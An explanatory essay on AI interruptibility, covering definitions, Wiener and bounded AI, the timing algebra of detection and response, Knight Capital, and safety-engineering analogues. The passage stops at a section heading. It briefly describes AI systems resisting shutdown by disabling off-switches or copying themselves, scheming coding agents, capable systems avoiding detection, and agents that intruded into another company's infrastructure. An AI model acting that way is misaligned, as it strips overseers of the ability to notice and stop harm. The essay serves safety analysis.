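# Interruptibility as a safety layer: noticing and stopping an AI system's harms before they become unacceptable

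## What it means to rely on stopping an AI system in time

Interruptibility is the degree to which the people in charge of an AI system can stop the system and its ongoing effects on the world in time. It matters most for systems that nobody can prove are safe. A company can still argue that the risk of using such a system is tolerable because people will notice any harm while it is small and stop the system before the harm becomes unacceptable.

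The argument matters more now that developers build agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, accounts and web browsers. A chatbot's mistake usually changes nothing until a reader acts on it. An agent can directly sell off an investment portfolio or erase a filesystem, two examples from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of who may halt a running system and on what evidence.

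An effect is a change that the system causes in the world, as opposed to the text it produces. The operator is whoever can halt the system, which may be its developer, its deployer or the company that hosts its computing. The unacceptable level is the amount of harm that interruption is meant to prevent. The detection threshold is the amount of harm at which operators first notice that something is wrong. The window is the time harm takes to grow from the detection threshold to the unacceptable level. The response time runs from when harm reaches the detection threshold until the halt takes effect. Relying on interruption means betting that harm will reach the detection threshold before the unacceptable level, and that the response time will be shorter than the window.

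### Preventing, interrupting and repairing

Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its file server. The firm can prevent the loss of files by withholding permission to delete anything. It can rely on interruption by allowing deletions but having someone watch the log and cut the agent's access when the wrong folders start to disappear. Or it can rely on repair by keeping backups and restoring whatever the agent destroys.

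A sensible firm tries to prevent harms, interrupt them and repair them, but each depends on something different. To prevent a harm, the firm has to foresee it. To repair a harm, the firm needs something to restore from, and for a leaked secret or a dead patient there is nothing. To interrupt a harm, the firm has to notice it while it is still happening and act faster than it grows. The firm does not have to forecast the particular harm or be able to undo it, which is why interruption appeals to people who work with systems they do not fully understand.

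Few people who write about AI risk now expect prevention alone to be enough. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes from the growing number of incidents that efforts to prevent harm are not sufficient on their own. It makes society's capacity to withstand failures a main heading, beside risk assessment, development and control. Perez goes further and plans for the stop itself to fail. The first layer of his proposed legal reform is meant to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system, and the second provides safeguards in case the stop does not work.

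### Two senses of one word

People use "interruptible" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a system is interruptible if it does not resist being halted. For example, it does not disable its off-switch or copy itself to another computer. In the wide sense, a system is interruptible if operators can halt it and its effects in time. A safety argument needs the wide sense, of which non-resistance is one part. According to Perez, engineers have made the most progress on that part, though he finds no robust solution yet.

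An accident involving a machine with no intelligence shows how much the narrow sense leaves out. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was within reach. As Perez recounts from press reports, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later. The failure lay entirely with the people around the escalator, since it did nothing to prevent them from stopping it.

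The wide sense also covers stopping a system's effects, which can end separately from the system itself. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion into its infrastructure without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, which it had been testing. So a victim may be able to stop an agent's effects on its own machines without having any control over the agent. Something an agent started may also keep running after the operator shuts the agent down.

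### From Wiener's factory to bounded AI

Doubts about whether people can stop machines in time are older than most of the field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that human criticism of a machine comes too late to matter if understanding the machine takes longer than its operation. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was answering a popular belief that people can always step in to control a machine because people built it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but thought this understanding could come too late. He compared the problem to driving, where a car may already have hit a wall by the time the driver reacts to what he senses and stops it.

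Wiener's argument concerns feedback as well as speed. He pointed out that human action depends on feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because his limbs send him no reliable signal of their position. Similarly, an operator with a working switch but no information cannot tell when to use it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, where unsalable stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is not especially fast, and the owner could have stopped it at any time during those six months if he had known that he should.

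Wiener also used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The apprentice has the opposite problem from the factory owner. He can see the water rising, but if he had to search his master's books for the charm to stop it, he might drown before he found it.

Wiener therefore concluded that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. The purpose has to be correct because people can no longer interrupt the machine. It does not strictly follow that a somewhat wrong purpose is tolerable wherever people can still intervene, but anyone who relies on interruption has to believe something close to that.

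In *Cybernetics* (second edition, 1961), Wiener questioned a claim he had often heard, that learning machines pose no new danger because people can turn them off when they feel like it. He argued that users can turn a machine off effectively only if they know whether the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee that they know. His evidence was a checkers program that could learn to beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of operation. This shows that a designer can fail to foresee a machine's play, but not that he would fail to notice a disaster.

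Adam Shimi later raised the same worry in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), which describes AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) as the problem of dealing with optimisation that is both unbounded and atomic. Optimisation here means pushing the world towards some set of states. It is unbounded when it is finite but has no known limit. "Atomic" comes from distributed computing, where other processes cannot observe an atomic operation halfway through. Shimi used the word to mean "uninterruptible in practice", so a process counts as atomic even if it is physically possible to stop, as long as stopping it would take enormous resources or require solving some very hard problem.

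Shimi, like Wiener, lists speed among the things that make a process atomic in practice. He also lists inscrutability, since developers who compete on capability will often give up understanding what their systems are doing, and failures of coordination, which Wiener's article does not treat as an obstacle to stopping. If only an economy-wide decision could stop a process, and each participant gains by carrying on while the others stop, the process may run to its end even though people can see it happening and it moves at a human pace. Interruptibility then depends on the operators as much as on the machine. It can also decline when operators choose to remove human supervision. Shimi notes that supervision becomes the slowest step in an automated process, so operators are always tempted to drop it once the system looks good enough.

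### Noticeable before unacceptable

If the danger lies in effects that are unbounded and non-interruptible, one response is to build systems whose effects are bounded and interruptible. Mateusz develops this proposal in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, for a world where neither a slowdown of AI progress nor a technical solution to alignment looks likely to come in time. Developers would aim to build systems capable enough in a chosen domain to be very useful but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe, a range he calls a Goldilocks zone. The zone's edge is an upper bound, a justified limit on what a system can do or what its actions can cause.

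Interruption is a second layer of safety for cases where developers are unsure whether a system is below the upper bound. According to Mateusz, this layer assumes that "before the system's effects become unacceptable, they will first become noticeable", and that once people notice the effects, they will be able to prevent them. He likens work in this region to playing with fire while keeping enough extinguishers in stock. He also holds that interruptibility depends on the upper bound, since limiting what a system can do makes it easier to interrupt.

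The wording moves from "noticeable" to "noticing", but an effect can be noticeable without anyone noticing it. It is noticeable if someone who looked in the right place would see it. The man on the Somerville escalator was noticeable in this sense for more than twenty minutes. To notice an effect, someone has to be looking and has to recognise what they see as a reason to stop. Mateusz's own list of what operators should be able to do is more demanding than his assumption: monitor the system's behaviour to predict its effects, work out early enough whether those effects are undesirable, and intervene reliably. He expects this to be feasible when the system works in a limited domain that its operators know relatively well. By the same standard, he rules out high-stakes domains that people understand poorly, such as the automation of AI safety research.

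He offers this as a conjecture, with little support. His full answer to how to ensure interruptibility is "Standard cybersecurity". He also notes that the whole approach might fail because a very capable system could scheme in ways people cannot see. When a reader asked how the idea differs from corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown from overseers), the reply was that bounded systems are not powerful enough to need full corrigibility. The reply is coherent, but it makes the approach depend almost entirely on keeping systems bounded.

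Mateusz arranges the requirements in a table with two rows, for effects inside and outside the system's domain, and two columns, for how bounded and how interruptible those effects are. Each cell contains only a question. One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for candidate drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small lab-grown tissues that mimic an organ. Filled in for that assistant, with the bounds taken from his description and the column on interruption added as an illustration, the table might look like this:

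| | How bounded are the effects? | How interruptible are the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the laboratory** | An independent person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before it runs. The search favours drugs similar to ones already tested. The worst likely result is damaged equipment. | Staff can cancel a test that takes days. They may have no time to stop a violent reaction once it has begun. |
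| **Outside the laboratory** | The assistant lacks the skill to persuade people or to copy itself to other computers. Animal and human trials stand between a promising result and the public. | Regulators can withdraw a harmful drug, but patients have already taken it, and some harms appear only years later. Laboratory staff could do little about an escaped copy. |

The bottom-right cell is the weakest. Mateusz says that operators need stronger assurance that they can interrupt a system when its possible effects are larger or less certain. Outside the laboratory, the possible effects are largest and operators are least able to halt them. Interruption therefore cannot make up for a doubtful bound there, which fits his view that bounds should be stricter outside the domain than inside it.

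The example also includes strikingly little interruption. The check before each experiment and the cautious search are both prevention. The trials come closer to interruption, since they expose a small group to a drug first, so harm may show up while few people are at risk. The only safeguard Mateusz mentions for use during an experiment is correcting faults and accidents as they occur, and he lists that among the abilities the assistant needs.

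### The definition in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

By 2026, interruptibility had become a named principle in international guidance. Principle 8 of a companion report by Bengio and colleagues on managing risks from agents defines it as the ability of human operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with.

This goes beyond the assumption in the bounded AI post in two respects. One is that the definition requires tamper resistance, which is the narrow sense of interruptibility. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms as system-level privileges, outside the agent's reasoning process, so that the agent cannot switch them off. They acknowledge that this advice is limited in scope, since the companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning,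 but not agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while functioning exactly as engineered.

The other addition is reversal. Under Principle 8, whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs must revert the agent's effects when necessary, as well as end its execution. Halting an agent does not restore the files it has deleted, and harm that continues or remains after a halt is called residual harm. Requiring reversal makes one kind of repair part of interruptibility and makes the standard very hard to meet. Bengio and colleagues warn in the same passage that an agent's actions may be irreversible. No operator can satisfy the definition as written for such actions, so the practical choice is to prevent them or accept the loss.

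Stopping a system safely is also demanding, because a halt can itself cause damage if it leaves something half finished. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state, meaning that the halted system and whatever depends on it cause no further harm. Perez observes that the requirement is rarely specific enough to settle what counts as a safe state, or who may press the button and when.

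Principle 8 also covers timing in less detail than Wiener did. Operators who can stop an agent at any time still have to know when to do so, and an owner with full power to stop and reverse his bottle machines would still go bankrupt if the news reached him six months late. Bengio and colleagues treat continuous monitoring under a separate principle, runtime assurance, and leave each deployer to decide how serious an anomaly must be before anyone intervenes.

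## How fast operators must respond

How fast operators must respond depends on how fast the harm grows. A two-hour response is quick enough for a fault that worsens over weeks, but too slow for a computer worm that doubles its reach every few minutes. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem and interrupt it "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Simple algebra turns that phrase into a condition operators can check.

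### Harm that multiplies

Suppose an agent is breaking into computers on a network, and every computer it takes over helps it to attack more. Harm then grows in proportion to the harm already done. Write V for the detection threshold, U for the unacceptable level, R for the response time and g for the growth rate. At a time t after harm reaches the detection threshold,

harm = V × e^(g × t)

Harm reaches U when e^(g × t) equals U/V. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides gives the length of the window, and operators are in time only if their response fits inside it:

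R ≤ ln(U/V) / g

Suppose V is 10 compromised machines and U is 10,000. Harm must grow a thousandfold to get from V to U, which takes almost exactly ten doublings. Operators who need two hours to respond can stop it in time only if it doubles no faster than every 12 minutes. For operators who need four days, the limit is one doubling every 9.6 hours. If stopping the Hugging Face intrusion had depended on OpenAI, the response would have taken at least four days, because OpenAI needed that long to trace it.

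These numbers are an illustration. Real harm seldom keeps one growth rate, and a worm slows down as it runs out of machines to infect. Still, the formula brings out something that is easy to miss, which is that a faster response is worth much more than earlier notice. Operators who cut their response time from two hours to one can cope with harm that doubles every six minutes. To cope with the same harm in two hours, they would have to notice it at a hundredth of one machine. Halving the detection threshold buys just one more doubling. (What raises the threshold in practice is a matter for a later section.)

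Delay also greatly increases the harm. If the number of compromised machines doubles every 12 minutes and reaches 10,000 after two hours, operators who take three hours to respond will face more than 300,000.

The formula assumes that harm stops growing when the operators halt the system. Often it does not, for instance because stolen passwords still work. If harm multiplies by a factor m after the halt, operators have to stop the system before harm reaches U/m:

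R ≤ ln(U/(m × V)) / g

With m equal to 10, operators who need two hours to respond can cope only with harm that doubles no faster than every 18 minutes. With m equal to 1,000, they have no time to respond, because when they notice 10 compromised machines, the other 9,990 are already bound to be compromised.

How fast harm grows depends on the agent's surroundings as well as on the agent. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulates attacks on networks in which AI speeds up the discovery of security flaws. The faster the discovery, the sooner attackers hold 20% of the network, weighted by how critical each machine is. Attacks do more damage in networks with hubs and short paths than in random ones. Once flaws arrive faster than defenders can fix them, the backlog grows quickly. Defenders with a growing backlog presumably also take longer to reach any one problem, so faster discovery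 could both shorten the time available to respond and lengthen the response. The simulation is much better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

### Recognising, deciding and halting

Response time is the sum of three delays: the time operators take to recognise that what they have noticed is a reason to stop, the time someone with authority takes to decide to stop, and the time the halt takes to work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides intervention in much the same way, into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but adds that these activities may overlap and that nobody has to wait for a full explanation. An automated limit can cut off an agent's access on a warning sign, before any human understands the problem, so the response takes only as long as the mechanism takes to act.

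When people have to approve a coordinated response, their decisions and approvals usually account for most of the delay. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tests language models on the logs of a cyberattack whose core took 60 seconds. The slowest model analysed five minutes of logs in under two minutes. Since human approval is usually the slower step, the paper concludes that security teams should compare the speed of analysis with the speed of the response instead of the speed of the attack. That comparison can help a team decide whether to buy a faster detector, but the whole response still has to finish before the attack does its damage. According to the paper, ransomware may finish encrypting files in under five minutes. If approval takes an hour, the team loses those files even if the analysis was fast.

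Automating the response shortens it but does not make it instant. *AIR* (2026) presents an incident-response system for agents and times each stage separately. Containing an incident and restoring the environment typically took about as long as the agent's own execution, because the system, like the agent, had to operate tools to restore things. That time includes some repair, so cutting the agent off may be faster. The automation can also break, so *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such incidents, recommends circuit breakers that disconnect the AI system by default if the breaker itself is compromised, without waiting for someone to notice the problem.

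Halting can take a while even when someone else has already made the decision and the operator complies. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, including Claude Fable 5, which the company had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to a news report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. With the thresholds from the worked example, a halt that took 90 minutes would be too slow for harm that doubles in less than nine minutes, even if recognising the harm and deciding to halt took no time.

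Operators could shorten all three delays by having someone with authority watch the agent constantly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that this will often work. People struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed, particularly when many agents interact. Constant oversight can also cost so much that it undermines the point of deploying an agent that works on its own.

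### Harm that adds up at a steady rate

Some harm adds up without multiplying. If a system does r units of harm per hour, harm reaches V + r × R by the time the halt takes effect. Operators are in time if

r ≤ (U − V) / R

With the same thresholds as before, operators who need two hours can tolerate 4,995 newly compromised machines an hour, and operators who need four days can tolerate 104. Earlier notice makes almost no difference here. Noticing the first machine instead of the tenth would raise the two-hour limit from 4,995 to about 5,000. Responding late also does less harm, since each extra hour adds only one more hour's worth of harm.

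The stockbroker Knight Capital suffered roughly this kind of harm on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight had installed new code on the system that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers. Old code on that server, unused since 2003, no longer kept track of when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling. While processing 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks, had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own, and lost over $460 million.

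Knight took on an average of nearly $150 million of unwanted positions per minute, and each minute eventually cost it about $10 million. The previous October, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and it had stayed in business. If Knight had been willing to accept another loss of that size but no more, it would have had about 44 seconds to recognise the problem, decide what to do and halt the system, assuming its total loss built up evenly over the 45 minutes.

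Senior staff at Knight noticed something was wrong when the market opened, because they saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in under a second at the average rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that stopped orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts. Since the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from, and the system kept trading while they looked for the fault.

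The delay came from recognising the problem and deciding what to do. Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance for staff on handling a serious incident. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff also increased the rate of harm when they attempted a repair by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old code too. Attempting repairs on a live system may therefore change how fast harm grows during the response.

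Knight also had an earlier chance to prevent the loss. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails mentioning an error involving the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Stopping the system during the 89 minutes between the first email and the opening would have cost Knight far less than $460 million, but once the market opened it had only seconds to act.

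A human operator could not plausibly have responded fast enough. An automatic limit would not have needed human action, and Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to block orders that would exceed pre-set limits. The SEC (2013) brought its first enforcement action under that rule against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million.

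### Harm in a single step

Neither formula helps when a single action takes harm from below the detection threshold to above the unacceptable level. For example, an agent might publish a secret or delete the only copy of a database. The window then has zero length, so operators cannot respond in time.

| How harm grows | Condition for stopping in time | Limit if R is 2 hours | Limit if R is 4 days |
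|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplies at rate g | R ≤ ln(U/V) / g | Doubles every 12 minutes | Doubles every 9.6 hours |
| It adds up at rate r | r ≤ (U − V) / R | 4,995 machines an hour | 104 machines an hour |
| One action jumps past U | None | No safe limit | No safe limit |

*The limits use V = 10 and U = 10,000 machines, and assume that harm stops growing at the halt.*

Operators can hold an action back until they have checked it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a case where developers promise to take down a coding agent once they confirm that it is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). One objection is that detection and take-down take time, and the agent's code may reach a product before anyone acts. The paper's answer is to block the code from merging into the shared codebase until it passes a review. A slow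 review then delays the developers but does not let harm through.

This prevents harm only if the reviewers catch the problem. If merged code turns out to be bad, the paper proposes a quarantine in which developers trace everything the agent has contributed since the agent was last known to be clean, remove it from every build and check it again. They can do this because the code stays in places they control, so quarantine would not help with a secret that had been published.

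### Process safety time and the fault-tolerant time interval

Chemical plant engineers have long had to design around the same condition, and they do so using process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines this as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A safety function might, for example, close a valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. This example comes from the guidance to IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, which India reissued as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008).

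Process safety time starts at the failure, but the safety system acts only when the pressure reaches a set value, the trip point. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note for safety engineers, therefore measures from the trip point, since the time of the original failure may be impossible to establish. The trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) gives separate names to the interval from the failure to the trip point and the interval from the trip point to the limit that the equipment can withstand. It calls the second interval the available response time, which is the same as the window, with the trip point as V and the design limit as U.

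Plant engineers choose V deliberately. According to the IEC 61511 guidance, the trip point has to lie outside the normal operating range and below the hazardous value, with an allowance for the system's response and measurement error. Engineers can therefore work backwards from the response time to the pressure at which the response must start. If that pressure falls inside the normal range, the plant would shut down in ordinary use, so they need a faster response or a different design. Operators of an AI agent rarely have a single measurement on which to set a trip point.

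A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. Dearden explains that the margin is needed because equipment slows with wear, as valves stick and dirt builds up on sensors. He adds up the response times of the sensor, the logic that interprets its signal and the device that acts on it, each at the end of its service life. The total must fit within the process safety time after an allowance for error in the trip setting. The half rule allows for response times to grow by about 7% a year for ten years. He considers the rule somewhat arbitrary and would set the margin to suit the equipment. People's responses may also slow in the time between a drill and an accident.

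The guidance also includes people in the calculation. When a safety function depends on an operator, everything the operator needs in order to act counts as part of that function, including the alarm and the shutdown switch. The guidance warns against grouping identical switches for different equipment, because an operator under stress may press the wrong one.

Car makers use the fault-tolerant time interval, which ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within that time. Using the minimum matters because a response that is fast enough for the average fault fails in the worst case. For an AI system, the corresponding choice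 is to put the fastest plausible growth rate into the formula, not the expected one.

The frequency of checks also matters. The chip maker Texas Instruments tells engineers who use its microcontrollers to check for faults often enough that the chip can detect a fault, react and reach a safe state within the interval. An operator who reviews an agent's logs once a day may take up to a day to notice a problem, however fast the off-switch works.

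Even in cars, the interval is hard to determine. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 calls for dividing the interval into parts but gives very little guidance on how to do so. Jones and colleagues find that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins, which marks the end of the interval. They propose calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, relative speed and road conditions, and treating a chosen score as the start of the event. They then inject faults, measure how long the score takes to reach that level, and take the shortest time for each hazard.

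This method works well for a machine whose dangerous faults engineers can list and reproduce. An AI agent's operators have the same difficulty saying when harm becomes unacceptable, and they may not know which failures to reproduce.

### Braking distance and recoverable states

Harm need not grow in any of the three patterns above for the question to have a precise form. Consider a driver heading towards a wall. The car travels some distance while the driver reacts, and more while it brakes. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a,

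stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

A driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 30 metres to stop from a speed of 15 metres per second, and 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If a wall is 60 metres ahead, only the slower driver can still stop in time, though the faster driver hasn't hit anything yet and may still feel fine.

Control theorists describe such situations using states. A state is everything about the system that affects what happens next, which here means the car's position and speed. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) sets out three standard concepts. The failure set contains the states to avoid, such as being inside the wall. A backup policy is a fixed way of getting to safety, such as braking hard. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup policy avoids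 failure and brings the system to where it can stay safe.

A safety filter checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. If the action would lead to a state in the recoverable set, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter switches to the backup policy. For a driver, this means accelerating only if the car could still stop afterwards. If the car starts in a recoverable state, every permitted action keeps it in one, so braking always remains an option.

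The guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires a robot that relies on braking to plan further ahead than the time it needs to stop under maximum braking. If it plans two seconds ahead but needs three to stop, it can approve a movement that ends in a crash.

The viability set, the widest version of this idea, contains every state from which some sequence of actions keeps the system out of the failure set indefinitely. The recoverable set is usually smaller, because it includes only the states from which one chosen backup policy can do this. A driver who could swerve around the wall is in a viable state even after it is too late to brake. A filter that can only brake will intervene earlier than necessary. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares several designs by the set of states in which each leaves the normal controller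 alone. A larger set means fewer interventions for the same safety guarantee.

The timing condition is a simple case of the same idea. Rearranging it gives the largest amount of harm from which operators can still recover:

harm ≤ (U/m) × e^(−g × R)

Suppose U is 10,000 machines, R is two hours and m is 1. If harm doubles every 30 minutes, operators can still recover at 625 compromised machines; if it doubles every 12 minutes, they can recover at about 10. If it doubles every six minutes, the limit is about a hundredth of a machine, so they would have to stop the agent before it compromised anything. For a fast system, the right test is therefore whether a stop begun now would finish in time, not whether harm is still small once it becomes visible.

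A filter can apply that test because its designers have a model of how each action changes the state and a description of what counts as failure. Engineers can write down both for a car approaching a wall, but it is hard to see how anyone would fully specify either for an agent with a web browser and a company credit card. Control theory therefore makes clear what AI operators need to know, but offers little help in finding it out.

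### Four rough indicators

Operators who cannot estimate a growth rate can still ask simpler questions. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, propose four "timely intervention indicators" for judging whether people could step in before an accident:

| Indicator | What the assessor records | Closest part of the timing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours) | How long harm takes to develop |
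| Observability | How well people can see the system's relevant inner state, from 0 (a black box) to 5 | The detection threshold |
| Human attention | Hours a day that an operator spends monitoring when nothing seems wrong, or the time between checks | The time to recognise a problem |
| Correctability | How easily an operator can manage a failure, from 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) | The time to halt, and the harm that follows |

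The last column is an interpretation, and the match is loose because a long delay before the first effect does not guarantee slow growth afterwards. The indicators also do not treat the decision to stop a system as a separate step, although that decision was a large part of the trouble at Knight. Operators could monitor a system continuously and have a working off-switch, but still take 45 minutes to decide whether to use it.

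Their advantage is that an assessor can fill them in before anything has gone wrong, and some answers make the algebra unnecessary. Automated trading, which Williams and Yampolskiy give as an example of short delays, can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before operators realise that anything is wrong. A high score for observability does not help if the delay is only seconds and the operator checks weekly. Weekly checks alone can delay a response by seven days, which in the worked example is too slow for any harm that doubles in less than about 17 hours.

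The indicators also affect one another. Williams and Yampolskiy say that operators pay less attention to a system and understand it less well as it becomes more automated. They also lose practice at doing the task, so taking over becomes harder. Correctability is high if operators can turn the AI off without disrupting anything or if a backup can quickly replace it, and low if the larger system cannot run without the AI. An organisation's response time may therefore grow as it comes to rely on an AI system, even if the off-switch stays the same.

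## Why stopping in time needs an upper bound on the system

An AI system can improve while the organisation that runs it stays the same. A more capable agent can usually do harm faster. The harm may also be harder to notice, and the agent may be harder to stop. Operators who could stop last year's agent in time may be too late to stop this year's with the same staff, logs and off-switch.

### How capability shortens the window

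Suppose the harm from the agent that breaks into computers becomes unacceptable at 10,000 compromised machines. A less capable version doubles the number of compromised machines every hour, and operators notice it at 10 machines, so they have about 10 hours to stop it. A more capable version doubles the number every six minutes and hides well enough that operators don't notice it until it has compromised 1,000 machines, so they have about 20 minutes.

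| | Operators notice at 10 machines | Operators notice at 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubles every hour** | About 10 hours | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| **Doubles every six minutes** | About 1 hour | About 20 minutes |

The window shrinks mainly because harm grows faster. Doubling ten times as fast cuts the window to a tenth, whereas noticing the agent at a hundred times as many machines cuts it to a third. If harm doubled only once an hour, operators who take two hours to respond could still stop the agent in time if they noticed it by the time it reached 2,500 machines.

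The evidence that capability speeds up harm is fairly direct. In the network simulation described earlier, faster discovery of security flaws let attackers take over machines sooner. The argument that capability also delays notice is more theoretical. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, reasons that a more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect and correct, and may attempt only the others. Capability may also lengthen the response, even indefinitely. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people who wait for signs of dangerous general capability before shutting a system down may find that it can already prevent the shutdown.

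Practice can speed up people's responses only so far, because someone still has to read an alert, understand it and act, which can take minutes even in a well-drilled team. The time available to stop a harm before it becomes unacceptable has no comparable lower limit as systems become more capable. At some level of capability, that time is as short as the fastest human response. Above that level no team can act in time, so the upper bound has to keep the system below it.

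Faster teams raise this level less than one might hope. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of the agent doubles twice as fast as the one before and reaches twice as many machines before anyone notices. Starting from the modest version, the windows are about 10 hours, 4.5 hours, 2 hours, 52 minutes and 22 minutes. A team that needs two hours copes with the first two generations and just misses the third. A team that responds four times as fast, in half an hour, copes with only two more generations.

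The argument fails where something other than the system limits how fast harm can happen. Even a very capable AI laboratory assistant cannot make tissue grow faster, so harm that depends on growing tissue may leave days to respond. Automatic mechanisms can also shorten the response time, since a spending limit or a circuit breaker can act in under a second. But these mechanisms react only to what their designers chose to measure, and there is a limit to how fast they can respond, so they raise the limit on tolerable capability without removing it.

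### From a bound to a guarantee

Mateusz writes, "A lower bound on interruptibility thus follows from an upper bound on capabilities/effects." If developers can establish an upper bound on a system's capabilities or effects, they can count on at least a certain ability to interrupt it. This inference requires more premises than he gives.

At best, a capability bound limits how fast a system can do harm in a particular environment. Knight Capital's trading software was far less capable than any modern agent, but it was connected to the stock market, and each minute of its trading eventually cost the firm about $10 million. Operators also need to know how large the harm will be by the time they notice it. Wiener's bottle factory was slow and simple, but its owner still learned of the problem too late. And the system must be unable to make the operators' response take longer. It could do so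 by copying itself elsewhere, or just by being useful, since Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to keep benefiting from a system when they should shut it down.

A bound on effects may give operators almost no extra time to interrupt a system, unless it lies below the unacceptable level, in which case they don't need to interrupt it. For example, suppose a worm can infect at most 50,000 machines and slows down as it runs out of targets. If it starts by doubling every 12 minutes, it takes less than four minutes longer to get from 10 machines to 10,000 than a worm with no limit. To know how much time they have, operators need a bound on the rate of harm.

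The inference works for railways because engineers and regulators have supplied the missing premises. As Perez observes, no regulation can make a train stop faster than its brakes allow. But rules can limit a train's speed, keep it a certain distance from the next train and set a standard for its brakes, so that it can stop in time.

Suppose a train brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and its driver reacts instantly. It needs 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 1,600 metres to stop from 40. If the driver can see a danger signal 1,000 metres ahead, the train must travel no faster than about 31 metres per second to stop before reaching it. That speed limit guarantees a timely stop only because the railway also knows the sighting distance and the strength of the brakes. According to Perez, a train resists stopping only through its momentum.

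A corrigible system that never resists a halt would still need the bound, because resistance is only one cause of a slow response. Knight's software did not resist being stopped, and the response was still slow. A more ambitious kind of corrigible system would also warn operators about its own mistakes and wait for approval before taking a risky step. If developers knew how to build one, the case for a bound would be much weaker.

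The comments under Mateusz's post give little reason to expect such a system soon. The reader who raised corrigibility thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work on the idea, had failed to find a simple and coherent specification for it. The reader believed the institute now imagined applying the principles of corrigibility to an AI bounded enough to perform a "pivotal act", a single step that would prevent others from building dangerous AI. The reader added that even the search for a coherent specification had been aimed at a bounded system.

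### A reactor below prompt criticality

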